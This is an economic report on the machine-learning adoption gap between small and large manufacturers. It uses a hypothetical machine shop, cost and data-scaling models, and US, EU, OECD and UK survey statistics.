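# Machine learning in small manufacturing firms: the adoption gap and the role of data and technical staff

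## Small factories, machine learning and what counts as adoption

Machine-learning software derives a rule from examples, called training data, instead of following a rule written by a programmer. Given thousands of photographs of metal castings, each marked good or cracked, a machine-learning program builds a procedure for sorting new ones. Factories use such programs to inspect products, predict breakdowns, plan work and forecast orders. Small manufacturers use them less than large ones do, for which there is more than one plausible reason.

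### How small is small

Nearly all US manufacturers are small. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) puts small and medium-sized firms at 98% of the country's manufacturing base. Census figures in the National Association of Manufacturers' *Facts About Manufacturing* (2026) show that all but 4,177 of the 239,265 manufacturing firms in 2022 had fewer than 500 employees. Around three-quarters had fewer than 20. Yet the 4,177 larger firms employed 59.1% of the sector's workers. An adoption rate, meaning the share of firms that report any use of AI, therefore mostly describes firms with fewer than 20 employees if it counts every firm equally. If it weights firms by their number of workers, the larger firms have more influence on it.

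According to *What SBA's New Size Standards Could Mean for Small Businesses* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, the 500-employee line is a convention that began in US federal contracting during the Second World War, and the Small Business Administration (SBA) kept it for manufacturers after its creation in 1953. Limits for federal programmes now vary by industry and run up to 1,500 employees. In August, SBA (2026) proposed raising many of them, including the limit for semiconductor makers, from 1,250 to 2,800. Statistical tables mostly still use 500.

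The European Union sets a lower limit than the United States. Under the European Commission's *SME definition*, a small or medium-sized enterprise has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. A company with 300 workers is small in American statistics and large in European ones, which makes direct comparisons unreliable. Eurostat's *Businesses in the manufacturing sector* (2025) sorts firms by headcount alone. In 2022 the EU had about 2.2 million manufacturing enterprises with 30 million workers, and those with 250 or more staff had 48.3% of the jobs and 66.0% of the value added. Value added per job was therefore roughly twice as high in large firms as in smaller ones. Part of this gap is due to industry mix, since large firms dominate oil refining and car making.

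A plant is also different from a firm, since it is a single site and a firm may own several. A plant with 40 workers may belong to a multinational that keeps a data-science team at headquarters. The European rules account for this by requiring some firms in a group to add in the group's figures, but a survey of plants will still record the site as small.

### A shop with forty people

A hypothetical machining firm has 40 employees and one plant. Its twelve computer-controlled lathes and milling machines cut metal parts, such as pump housings, brackets and shafts for farm machinery, to customers' drawings. Each year it runs 1,000 orders for 600 different parts, averaging 50 pieces an order, and scraps 2% of what it makes. It employs an estimator who prices jobs, a production planner, a quality inspector and a maintenance technician. A contractor looks after the office computers, and no employee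 writes software.

*2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* (Lee, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes the main factory uses of machine learning, most of which have some counterpart here. For inspection, a camera over the inspector's bench could flag scratches, burrs and the ripples that a vibrating tool leaves in metal. The shop could train a model on pictures of each kind of fault, or on pictures of good parts only and have it flag whatever differs from them. The second method avoids the shortage of faulty examples but usually cannot name the fault, as Sapoutzoglou, Ribaira and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing*. The name matters because different faults need different repairs. In printing, for example, a dusty stencil and a misaligned jig are fixed differently. Their case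 is the printing on Philips electric shavers, and even for this mass-produced product they had only 50 images of real defects from which to generate artificial ones.

In the machining shop, the inspector would have to label the pictures, because he or she knows which scratches a customer tolerates. Somebody else would have to mount the camera and lighting and choose how strict the system should be, since it can waste good parts by rejecting them and may let bad ones through to the customer. When an order arrives for a part that has no pictures, some of this work has to be repeated.

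A model that predicts machine failure is trained to detect patterns in sensor readings, such as vibration, temperature or motor current, that preceded past failures. It therefore needs a dated record of those failures as well as the readings. If a spindle, the rotating shaft that drives the cutting, lasts five years, twelve machines would have two or three spindle failures a year, probably on different makes of machine. A controls engineer would fit the sensors and connect them to a computer, and the technician would have to log every repair and note which alarms were false.

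Quoting and scheduling look more promising. The estimator prices each job by guessing the machining hours from the drawing, and the same hours are used to schedule jobs on the twelve machines. Past jobs could train a model to make that guess, since their records can include the drawing, metal, machine, expected and actual hours, price, and whether the customer accepted. Every order leaves some record, so the shop gains 1,000 examples a year without extra work. However, the order system may hold only the expected hours. Actual hours are recorded only if machinists clock on and off each job, and the planner would have to make sure they do. Someone would also have to connect the model to the order system and reconnect it after each software update.

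Demand forecasting models are trained on order history by customer and part. A shop that cuts to order keeps little finished stock, so a forecast would mainly help with buying metal and planning overtime. With 600 parts and 1,000 orders, most parts are ordered once or twice a year, and a spreadsheet might do about as well. This use requires the least from staff, since whoever buys the metal could run it as a feature of purchased software if part numbers stay consistent.

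All of this takes either time from employees who already have full jobs or money to hire outsiders. NIST's *Manufacturing in America* notes that smaller manufacturers often cannot afford private consulting, advanced technology or specialised training.

### Industrial AI, generative AI and bought-in models

Engineers use the term "industrial AI" for AI used in production itself, including inspection, maintenance, scheduling and forecasting. The term is fairly recent. According to Lee and colleagues, researchers introduced it to stress that AI has to work in real industrial systems, at scale and with lasting performance. Economists now use it too. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI in American manufacturing, which they measured with the US Census Bureau for 2017 and 2021.

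Generative AI produces text, code or images on request. Its developer has already trained it on general material, so a firm can use it without any data of its own. An estimator might have a chatbot draft a reply to a customer, or a machinist might ask for a first version of a lathe program. A survey that asks about any AI use will count a shop that uses only a chatbot subscription alongside a car plant with cameras at every station. Measured adoption depended on the definition even before chatbots were common. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* that 22.8% of US plants had any AI use in 2021, and that the figure is far lower when weighted by intensity of use.

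The shop can also get machine learning by buying a product that contains a model, such as a camera system, a quoting package, or a lathe with a tool-wear alarm. The vendor has trained the model, perhaps on data from hundreds of other plants. The owner may not know that the alarm uses machine learning, and would then mistakenly answer "no" to a survey question about whether the shop uses it.

Buying a machine learning tool moves much of the data and staffing problems to the vendor but does not remove them, because models trained on one machine, line or factory often perform poorly on another, as Lee and colleagues point out. *Empowering Manufacturers with Privacy-Preserving AI Tools* (Ji, Shorland and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in the development of a tool that counts crystals in microscope images for a food manufacturer. The researchers began with a model pretrained on images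 of cell nuclei. It mistook blocks of the background grid for crystals and had trouble with air bubbles, so they had to dim the brightest areas of the images and train the model further on the new data. The manufacturer had also replaced its microscope camera with a sharper one, and the program used for the old images did not suit the new ones. University researchers fixed these problems, but a 40-person shop would have had to find someone to do that work.

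Software that writes code from plain instructions has made part of this work cheaper. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this but maintain that industrial-grade applications still require a lot of computer engineering. That judgement may soon be out of date for writing code, but it will probably hold longer for fitting sensors, labelling images and noticing when a new camera has caused an old program to malfunction.

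### Variety and volume

How much data a plant has depends on how it makes things as well as on its size. Operations textbooks classify factories by the variety and volume of their products, and Shah and Kirche describe the usual scheme in *Product-Process Matrix*. A job shop, such as a custom machine shop like the invented one, makes many different products to order in small numbers. A batch plant, common in food processing, makes a range of products in turn. Assembly lines make standard goods such as cars. A continuous-flow plant, such as an oil refinery, makes very few products in an uninterrupted stream. From job shop to continuous flow, automation and capital cost rise, the cost of each further unit falls, and switching products becomes slow and expensive. Real plants roughly follow this scheme. *An Empirical Analysis of the Product-Process Matrix* reports a strong correlation between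 process type and degree of customisation, based on data from managers at 144 US plants.

The machining shop makes 50,000 pieces a year and scraps 2% of them, which gives 1,000 faulty pieces. Spread over 600 designs, that is fewer than two per design on average, and those two may have different faults. A plant that makes 50,000 copies of one part with the same scrap rate has 1,000 faulty examples of that part. This comparison somewhat overstates the job shop's disadvantage, because a scratch on one steel bracket looks much like a scratch on another and a model might pool them. Pooling is harder for a hole drilled in the wrong place, because the right place is different on every drawing.

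Production type and firm size are separate, although people often confuse them. A small firm can bottle a single drink all year, and a large aerospace company can run job shops. Evidence that small firms adopt machine learning less may therefore partly reflect lower adoption by job shops.

### Digital plants without training data

The invented shop has plenty of digital equipment, but very little of the shop's data is ready to use for training a model. Customers send drawings as files, the machines run on programs, an order system holds prices and due dates, and a measuring machine saves a report for every part the inspector checks.

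Missing labels are the most common gap in the data. A machine's controller may record motor load every second but not which part was on the machine or whether it passed inspection. Someone has to match each reading to its outcome, which takes time and sometimes material. For injection moulding, where machines press molten plastic into a mould, *MouldIt* (2026) notes that labels require production trials and inspection of the parts, so the amount of training data becomes a central constraint.

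Faults are scarce because the plant works well. In many industrial problems, faulty examples make up less than 1% of the data, according to *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026), and new kinds of fault can appear after the model is trained. A plant can spoil parts on purpose to get more examples, but some faults are difficult to imitate, and the imitations have to match real faults.

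Lee and colleagues describe factories where modern information systems run alongside ageing equipment that lacks a standard communication protocol or any digital interface, and where each department stores its data separately. In the machining shop, three makes of controller write three file formats, and the oldest lathe has no network port. The most useful record may be on paper. The inspector writes "2 scrap" on the sheet that travels with the order but doesn't record the reason, and the sheet ends up in a filing cabinet.

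Large factories have these problems too, so a shortage can explain the gap only if it is worse in small firms or harder for them to overcome.

### Three candidate explanations

The shop's owner could give three reasons for not using machine learning. The shop may produce too little to justify the cost of cameras, sensors and installation, which is much the same whatever the volume. It may have too little data. Or it may have no one with the skill and time to set up a system and keep it working. Ji and colleagues assert that most small and medium-sized manufacturers lack both the data to train a model and the workforce to maintain one, though their paper is a case study of one tool, not a count of firms.

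A shop like this one has all three problems at once, so studying small firms alone will not show which one prevents adoption. But each problem leads to a different prediction. If low output is the obstacle, the owner will turn down even a system that works on delivery until the price falls far enough. If data are the obstacle, a small plant that makes one product all year should adopt about as readily as a large one. If staff are the obstacle, hiring or borrowing one capable engineer should noticeably increase adoption even where output stays low.

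## Economic theory: why firm size should matter

### Spreading a fixed cost

Whether a small shop produces enough to justify machine learning depends on the system's fixed cost and its savings per part. Suppose a system costs F dollars a year regardless of output and saves s dollars on each part after running costs. A plant making Q parts a year gains sQ − F, so it breaks even when Q equals F/s.

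In a hypothetical example, a camera inspection system costs $25,000 a year, including a year's share of the equipment and installation, and saves two cents a part, so a firm must make 1.25 million parts a year to break even. A shop making 200,000 parts would save $4,000, for a net loss of $21,000. The system would work no better in a plant making 5 million parts, but it would save $100,000 there, for a net gain of $75,000. If a vendor sold the same inspection as a service for $3,000 a year, break-even would fall to 150,000 parts and the shop would gain $1,000.

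The saving per part varies, and low-volume firms often make expensive parts. The 40-person machining shop makes only 50,000 pieces a year, so with a saving of two cents each it would lose money even on the $3,000 service. But if a scrapped piece costs it $40 and the system halves its 2% scrap rate, the saving is 40 cents a piece, or $20,000 a year. That is still too little to justify the $25,000 system but more than enough for the service. The return depends on how much money is at stake in the task, and the number of parts or employees is only a rough guide to that.

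Product variety, however, can cancel the saving. If the inspector needs an hour, at $35, to set up the system for each new design, 600 designs cost $21,000 a year, which is more than the system saves. At a saving of 40 cents a piece, an hour of setup pays off only if the shop makes at least 88 pieces of that design, and this shop averages 83. A firm ten times larger with the same 600 designs would average about 830.

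### What a custom vision system costs

These prices are made up, but economists have tried to estimate real ones. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) studied computer vision (software that interprets images). For each visual task in the US economy, they calculated whether a system as accurate as the workers would cost a firm less than the workers' time.

The researchers started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks, and hand-picked 414 tasks that a vision system could do. They then surveyed people familiar with each job about the highest error rate a worker could have and still count as qualified. Using a formula from earlier experiments, they converted that error rate into a number of training images, and then into a cost for data and computing. They added the cost of regular retraining and of the engineers who build and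 maintain the system, which they assumed would last five years. They compared the total with the workers' pay, multiplied by the share of their time that the task takes up.

The researchers' example is a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year and spending about 6% of their time checking ingredients. Automating those checks would save roughly $14,000 a year. In the model, the engineering costs $1,765,000 to build a system and $242,840 a year to maintain it. Over five years, at the researchers' 5% discount rate, this comes to about $630,000 a year, excluding data and computing costs. At those wages, a firm would need about 220 bakers for the savings to cover that cost.

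On this basis, firms would find it worthwhile to automate 23% of visual work, measured by pay. Nearly all of that is in very large firms. The median American employee works in a firm of 500 to 749 people, where almost no visual task is worth automating. A firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work. Even a firm with Walmart's 1.6 million US workers would leave about 15% of it to people. If the model is right, practically no manufacturer under the American 500-employee limit for small firms should be building its own vision system.

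The wages are from 2022 and the cloud-computing price is from April 2023. The engineering cost comes from a 2021 case study of a single IBM project that forecast demand rather than analyzing images. About four-fifths of the building cost went to six IBM engineers at $40,000 a month each. A small manufacturer would never commission such a project, so the researchers also priced a "bare-bones" version with free data, free computing and two part-time engineers. This raised the share worth automating from 23% to 49%. But by the same five-year calculation, it still costs about $159,000 a year, probably more than the machining shop pays its inspector.

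Two other assumptions matter for manufacturing. The model has no data on which occupations each firm employs, so it divides the workers at a single-site firm evenly among ten occupations. It assigns four people to each at a 40-person shop, where 25 might be machinists doing much the same work. The model also counts only saved labour, but a camera that catches faults early may save a factory more in scrap and returned goods than in inspectors' time. Svanberg and colleagues tested this roughly by doubling the value of every system, which raised the share only from 23% to 30%.

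*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, updates the analysis and lets firms automate a task partially, with the system narrowing down the answer and a worker finishing the job. It uses 2024 wages and raises engineering costs to 2024 prices, $2.14 million to build a system and $295,000 a year to maintain it. Under these assumptions, only 10.8% of the pay for visual work is worth automating, 8.4 points of it partially, and more than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing.

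The 23% and 10.8% estimates rest on different assumptions, so the fall does not show that vision systems became less attractive between 2024 and 2026. The researchers now have eight people label each image, and they require a system to match workers' typical accuracy, whereas the earlier study accepted the lowest tolerable accuracy. They kept the 2023 cloud price and adjusted engineering costs only for wages, which assumes that engineers need as many hours as before. Coding software has cut those hours, which suggests that 10.8% is too low for today, though it is hard to say by how much.

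### What more data buys

Large plants also collect more examples. A model's error is often inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times the data. The error of an average shrinks with more measurements for the same reason. If n independent measurements each have variance σ², their average has variance σ²/n, so its typical error is σ/√n.

If a shop with a true scrap rate of 2% estimates that rate from a sample of 1,000 parts, it will typically miss by about 0.44 percentage points. With 4,000 parts, it will typically miss by about 0.22. Training a model amounts to estimating many such quantities at once, so its error tends to shrink in a similar way, down to a minimum that more data cannot reduce. For example, adding photographs will not help a model detect scratches if they are all too blurred to show them. The examples also have to be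 independent. A thousand pictures from one bad batch may be little more useful than a few dozen from different batches.

The plant making 5 million parts has 25 times as many examples as the shop making 200,000, so its model has about a fifth of the avoidable error. The plant also applies this better model to 25 times as many parts. Doubling its data again would cut the remaining avoidable error by only 29%, so beyond some size the advantage hardly grows.

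The value of additional data also depends on what they describe. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, tested this on Amazon's retail sales forecasts. They separated the number of products, N, from the number of periods for which each product had been on sale, T. In theory, relative forecast errors should shrink at the rate 1/√N + 1/√T. In practice, forecasts improved as products built up a longer history, but adding more products made essentially no difference.

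This may conflict with the theory less than it seems. With 10,000 products, 25 periods and equal weight on both terms, the formula gives 0.01 + 0.20 = 0.21. Quadrupling the number of products lowers that to 0.205, while quadrupling the number of periods lowers it to 0.11. Amazon has so many products that the first term was probably already negligible.

The machining shop has 600 parts, most with hardly any history. With two periods of data for each part, the error would be 0.04 + 0.71 = 0.75. Pooling its records with those of 99 similar shops would give 60,000 parts but lower the error only to 0.71. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has estimated the weights for job shops, but they suggest that a forecasting vendor could sign up a hundred such shops and still have little to offer any of them.

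The curve is different for images, at least when the model is pretrained on a large general image collection. Li and colleagues trained such a model further on new sets of everyday photographs, with 13 to 1,300 pictures per category, and fitted a formula to the results. According to the formula, four times the data cuts the data-dependent part of the error by 46% when the model must distinguish 500 categories, which is close to the square-root rule. The cut is 18% with ten categories and only 3% with two.

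Sorting parts into good and faulty is a two-category task, so a small plant with a pretrained model may lose little by having few pictures. This weakens the case for data as the main obstacle in inspection. However, the researchers pretrained and tested their model on photographs from the same public collection, and scratches on steel may resemble those photographs less than the test images did, so technical tests on small industrial datasets are a better guide.

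Because the curve is flat, very high accuracy requires a great many images. In the formula that Svanberg and colleagues use, error falls with roughly the 0.12 power of the number of images, so halving the error takes about 320 times as many. Only firms with a great deal at stake would pay for that, so volume matters here too.

### Staff, routines and earlier digitisation

Economists call two inputs complements when having one raises the return on the other. In another invented example, a tool-wear alarm saves a shop $6,000 a year if nobody adjusts it, because it goes off so often that the machinists learn to ignore it. If an engineer tunes it, the alarm saves $20,000. The engineer therefore adds $14,000 a year per system but costs $100,000 a year to employ, so the hire is worthwhile for a plant with eight such systems but not for a shop with one.

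So a shop may lack technical staff because its output is too small for hiring someone to be profitable. If the shop could get the same engineer for one day a fortnight at the same daily rate, it would pay about $10,400 a year and gain $3,600. That depends on whether it can find part-time technical help locally or borrow an engineer from a public body.

The cost models do not account for this. Li and colleagues treat engineering as a fixed cost that does not affect how well the system works, and they assume this cost is the same for every firm, whether it has no engineers of its own or fifty.

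Management routines and earlier digitisation can also be complements to AI. McElheran and colleagues note that firms using AI already tend to be highly digitised and to rely on cloud computing, so it is easy to credit AI with gains from the earlier investment. They also distinguish make-to-stock plants, which build up inventory ahead of demand and so have always depended on forecasts, from make-to-order plants. Make-to-order plants gain less from better prediction because they wait for the order and manage uncertainty with short queues, visible signals such as cards and lights, and workers with authority to fix problems on the spot.

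The economists Milgrom and Roberts showed mathematically in 1988 that firms do better by committing to either stocking goods or making them to order than by mixing the two. A job shop has little choice but to make to order, since it cannot stock parts that customers have yet to design. This would limit its use of some kinds of machine learning, whatever its size. Inspection and quoting are probably exceptions, because a shop has to inspect parts and quote jobs whether or not it forecasts demand.

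Adapting a general technology to one plant is itself an expense. In Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, members of the same research team call this the "last mile" and argue that it persists even where good general models are available off the shelf. Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a manufacturer that wanted customers to photograph a broken part so that software could identify the replacement. No general model would have been trained on that firm's parts. Today's models might work better if the firm supplied catalogue pictures, but somebody would still have to photograph the parts and keep the catalogue current. Reorganising work around a new system can also temporarily lower output, the first stage of the productivity J-curve that plant-level studies have measured.

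### Why vendors might close the gap

There is a good argument that none of this should hold small firms back for long. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so a vendor can develop an inspection system once and sell it to thousands of shops. A machine builder can train a wear alarm on data from all the lathes of the same model that it has in the field. Small firms can buy these tools, as they buy their lathes, instead of developing them.

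Suppose a vendor spends $1 million a year on development and $1,000 a year on serving each customer. If it charges each customer $3,000 a year, it needs 500 customers to break even. With 5,000 customers, it could charge as little as $1,200 and still break even.

The cost models strongly support this. Svanberg and colleagues found that if a single system for each task served the whole economy, the share of visual work worth automating would rise from 23% to 88%, and that sharing within an industry would achieve most of the gain. Li and colleagues put the share at 96.7% if firms in the same narrow industry group used a common system, against 10.8% if each firm built its own. The machining shop's group would consist of machine shops and makers of screws, nuts and bolts, which are about as similar as a vendor's customers could be in practice.

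Both calculations compare the combined pay of all the workers doing a task with the cost of developing and running one system. They leave out the cost of selling the system and fitting a camera and lights in each plant. If installation and support cost $8,000 a year per site, the price cannot fall below that, however many customers there are, and the shop that stands to save $4,000 will never buy. The 88% and 96.7% are therefore upper limits. A shop needs to know how much of the cost is software, which vendors can spread across customers, and how much is labour on its own floor.

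Svanberg and colleagues doubt that vendors will expand their reach quickly. Firms resist change, and winning them over one at a time is expensive. The researchers cite a sales blogger's estimate that sellers of business software close as few as 20% of deals. Firms may also refuse to share the images a vendor needs for training, and a system built for one firm's version of a task may fail on another's. In the researchers' simulation, much of the automation arrives within a decade if vendors' reach grows by 20% a year, but it takes several decades at 5%.

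Some vendors already sell industry-specific AI tools, including one for classifying diamonds. Manufacturers can also buy cameras and machine tools with trained models inside, so Li and colleagues' claim that industry-specific AI services are generally not yet available seems too strong for manufacturing.

Pooling data should work best where customers own the same equipment. Ten thousand identical spindles give a machine builder more failures of the same kind to learn from than any single shop could collect in decades. Adding products did not improve forecasts at Amazon, and if that result carries over to factories, records of other firms' parts are less useful.

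Price is the remaining concern, because the 88% figure in the Brookings article holds only if prices are competitive. The article warns that high development costs could leave some markets with a single provider. A monopolist might still sell to small shops, but it could keep most of the savings.

### Telling the explanations apart

All of these mechanisms make large firms more likely to adopt machine learning, so a simple comparison of adoption by firm size cannot show which ones matter. Studying plants owned by larger companies does not help much either, because a parent company can share its software costs, data and engineers with them at the same time.

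Price changes can help show what holds small firms back. Firms held back only by fixed costs should respond to a price cut alone. If small firms lack staff or sound routines, they will buy a cheaper system, but many will get little from it or abandon it. In that case, a subsidy for equipment alone should achieve less than one that also pays for training or advice.

Ideally, one would isolate the effect of data by comparing two systems that cost the same, only one of which needs the plant's own records. A data shortage should make small firms less likely to adopt that system but should not affect their adoption of the other. Comparing chatbots with custom inspection systems is a weaker test because chatbots are far cheaper as well as needing no local data. One could also compare plants with equal output and equally varied products but different lengths of usable history. Plants with longer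 records should get more accurate models, a difference that fixed costs would not explain.

The three explanations also predict different results after adoption. If fixed costs are the only obstacle, a small plant that adopts should save about as much per part as a large one doing the same work. If the small plant has too little data, its model should make more mistakes. If complements matter, savings should vary widely among plants of the same size, depending on their staff and management.

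If vendors can spread costs across customers as well as the optimists expect, the adoption gap between small and large firms should narrow over time for standard products such as quoting software and tool-wear alarms. The gap should last longer for systems that someone has to fit to each part.

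## Official surveys: how large the gap is

Large firms are more likely than small ones to use AI in every official survey that reports rates by size, as the cost models predict. The ratio ranges from 1.6 to 4.3, depending on the country and year. Part of that variation comes from how statisticians word the question and whom they send it to.

### American firms by size

The US Census Bureau runs the most frequent of these surveys, the Business Trends and Outlook Survey. It divides 1.2 million employer businesses into six panels and sends a questionnaire to one panel every two weeks, so each firm receives it every twelve weeks. About 20,000 firms answer each round, according to the Federal Reserve staff note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026).

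According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 37% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI in early May, compared with 32% of firms with 100 to 249 employees and under 20% of firms with four or fewer. Between December and May, AI use rose only among firms with at least 20 employees.

The smallest firms have since caught up a little. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged the six surveys up to 4 October, which smooths out some of the sampling noise. He puts use at 40.7% in firms with 250 or more employees, 33.5% in those with 100 to 249 and 27.9% in those with 50 to 99. Below 50 employees the rate hardly varies: 23.8% for 20 to 49, 22.1% for 10 to 19, 21.1% for five to nine and 23.3% for one to four. Allen notes that young firms, which are more often small, are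 active users. That may explain the slightly higher rate in the smallest group, but the same may not hold for small manufacturers such as foundries.

*AI Adoption in US Manufacturing Has Quadrupled Since 2023* (Kronenberg, 2026), written for Digit, a company that sells software to manufacturers, tabulates Census data up to February. It reports that 13.9% of all manufacturers and 28.8% of large ones used AI. The rate for large manufacturers was 2.3 times the rate for small ones, which implies that about 12.5% of small manufacturers used AI. Around the same time, roughly 30% of large firms in all industries used AI, as did 18% of firms of all sizes. Small manufacturers were therefore well behind other small firms, although large manufacturers were close to other large firms.

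These manufacturing figures are rough. Kronenberg does not define "large" and "small." If manufacturers respond in proportion to their numbers, each survey reaches about 800, perhaps a few dozen of them large. The 28.8% figure could easily be off by several percentage points unless it averages many surveys.

### Three versions of one question

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". It then widened the question to any business function. Allen compared rates before and after the change in five industries. The manufacturing rate rose by 7.5 points, or 159%, which implies a rise from about 4.7% to 12.2%. This was the largest proportional increase of the five, compared with only 47% in professional services. A machine shop could not count drafting emails with a chatbot until the wording changed, but a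 law firm could already count drafting contracts with one, because that is part of producing its service.

The growth claimed in Kronenberg's title spans this change in the survey question. His series rises from 1.8% in September 2023 to 13.9% in February 2026. Under the old wording it had reached only about 4.7% by late 2025, and most of the remaining increase came from the new question.

In October 2026 the Bureau changed the wording again, after an executive order renamed AI. The survey question now uses the term "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that it used to be AI. So far the new name has made little difference to the reported rate of use. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026) lists the rate for all employer businesses as 24.6% in the last survey with the old name, and 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two. However, the question's new examples include computer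 vision for quality control, which may lead some manufacturers to count a system they had overlooked.

Some firms say they do not know whether they use AI. Allen puts the share at 10% or 11% of respondents in late 2025, and Kronenberg finds that it rose from 9.2% to 14.4% among manufacturers. He mostly interprets this as hesitation about adopting AI, but acknowledges that some manufacturers may be unsure whether their software contains it. The second explanation fits a shop that owns a lathe whose tool-wear alarm uses a trained model. If all the unsure manufacturers were users, the rate of AI use in manufacturing would double.

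The Census Bureau's survey of factories found much higher AI use. McElheran and colleagues report that 22.8% of plants had AI in 2021, two years before the two-week survey put the share of manufacturing firms at 1.8%. A fall of nine-tenths in two years is implausible. The factory survey was compulsory, went to about 28,500 plants and was designed to measure technology in production, so managers probably recalled tools that they would have missed when answering a single question about the last fortnight. It also counted any use, however slight, and it counted plants rather than firms, so a company with thirty sites could appear up to thirty times.

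### Europe, the OECD and Britain

Eurostat surveys enterprises with at least ten employees, which leaves out the smallest workshops. AI use in the EU rose from 8.1% in 2023 to 20% in 2025, according to Gruppo TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026), a digest of Eurostat's latest report. Inzonex's *State of AI Adoption in European Manufacturing 2026* (2026) gives Eurostat's 2024 rates as 41% for large enterprises, 21% for medium-sized ones and 11% for small ones. For 2025, *Firm Size and Sector Gaps in Enterprise AI Adoption* (2026) reports 23.06% for German enterprises with 10 to 49 employees and 56.99% for those with 250 or more. Germany changed its definition of an enterprise in 2025, so its figures are hard to compare with earlier ones.

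The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, compiles similar national surveys. OECD (2026) puts use in 2025 at 52.0% of large firms and 17.4% of small ones. Manufacturers were close to the average. The EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, using the same data, gives 19.1% for manufacturing, compared with 20.2% for all firms and 57.3% for information and communication firms.

*More than Just Plug & Play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses the Office for National Statistics (ONS) Business Insights and Conditions Survey to estimate adoption in Britain. In 2025, adoption rose steadily with firm size, from 24.3% of firms with fewer than ten staff to 44.4% of those with 250 or more.

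| Where and when | 10 to 49 employees | 250 or more | Gap in points | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2024 | 11% | 41% | 30 | 3.7 | Inzonex |
| OECD countries, 2025 | 17.4% | 52.0% | 34.6 | 3.0 | OECD |
| Germany, 2025 | 23.1% | 57.0% | 33.9 | 2.5 | *Firm Size and Sector Gaps in Enterprise AI Adoption* |
| UK, 2025 | 27.2% | 44.4% | 17.2 | 1.6 | Coyle and colleagues |
| US, October 2026 | about 23% | 40.7% | about 18 | 1.8 | Willison |

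Large American firms appear to lag large German ones by 16 points, even though the American figure is from a year later. Differences between the surveys are a more likely cause than a real gap in adoption. Eurostat asks about different kinds of AI separately, such as software that analyses written language, which gives respondents more chances to remember something their firm uses. The person filling in the American form at a large company may also not know what other departments use.

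Even within one survey, the adoption rate can differ several-fold depending on which firms are counted. In a separate ONS survey from 2023, Coyle and colleagues found that 8.6% of 7,525 firms used AI in their processes, 18.5% thought AI applicable but had not tried it, and half said it was not applicable to them. Their main analysis compared users only with the second group. Among the firms in those two groups, the adoption rate is about 32%.

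### Who answers

Polls by software vendors produce much higher figures for manufacturing than official surveys do. Parsec (2026), which sells software for running factories, polled 1,200 manufacturing leaders around the world in February and reported that 72% had adopted AI. Rootstock, which sells software for managing orders and stock, found 94% adoption, according to Industry Today's *Tech Survey Reveals 94% AI Adoption Among Manufacturers* (2026).

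Rootstock's 520 respondents lead digital-transformation projects at mid-sized and large manufacturers. The survey therefore excludes small firms, such as a 40-person machining shop, and larger firms without such projects, so it probably overstates adoption among manufacturers as a whole.

Parsec's 72% also includes a lot of tentative use. Only 10% had AI at scale and 22% were actively implementing it, while the other 40% were piloting it or at an early stage. The first two groups total 32%, close to the 28.8% that Kronenberg found for large American manufacturers. Parsec's poll is worldwide, so this may be a coincidence, but it suggests that pilots account for much of the difference between 72% and 28.8%.

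In an OECD survey of small and medium-sized firms conducted through online platforms, 61% used at least one AI application, whereas official statistics give 17% for small firms and 30% for medium-sized ones, according to Inc. Arabia's *OECD Report*. Firms that answer surveys on online platforms tend to be more digital than other firms.

Surveys of executives run by organisations with nothing to sell also give high rates. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that 69% of firms use AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's survey of US executives gave 78% in November 2025, weighting firms by employment. Allen thinks the mix of firms explains most of the gap between this figure and the 18% in the Census survey. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of US firms but 27.4%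 of the Atlanta survey's respondents.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, gives an employment-weighted rate of 32% for November 2025 to January 2026, so weighting accounts for only 14 of the 60 points between 18% and 78%. Some of the other 46 may come from the Atlanta question, which lists seven technologies, including robotics. A factory with a welding robot could answer yes without using any machine learning. Executives may also know of more uses than whoever completes the Census form, or feel some pressure to have an AI strategy.

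Payment records can be used to check the survey results without relying on anyone's memory. JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) tracked payments to more than 500 AI services by small firms that bank with Chase. By December 2025, 26.1% of those with employees had paid for AI at least once. The Census rate of about 18% should be lower because it covers only use within two weeks. The bank's data omit free tools and AI built into other software, so actual use is probably higher than 26.1%, but the official figure for small firms still looks plausible.

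Another payment measure gives a very different result. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for AI in September 2026. The data come from Ramp, a corporate-card company whose customers are not representative of American businesses.

### Whether the gap is closing

The share of small firms using AI across the OECD rose from 7% in 2023 to 17.5% in 2025, while the share of large firms rose from 30.4% to 52.1%, according to the International Council for Small Business's *SME AI adoption gap widens* (2026). The OECD's own announcement differs by only 0.1 percentage points for 2025. The OECD's *AI Adoption by Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (2025) gives rates of 11.9% for small firms and 40% for large firms, probably for 2024.

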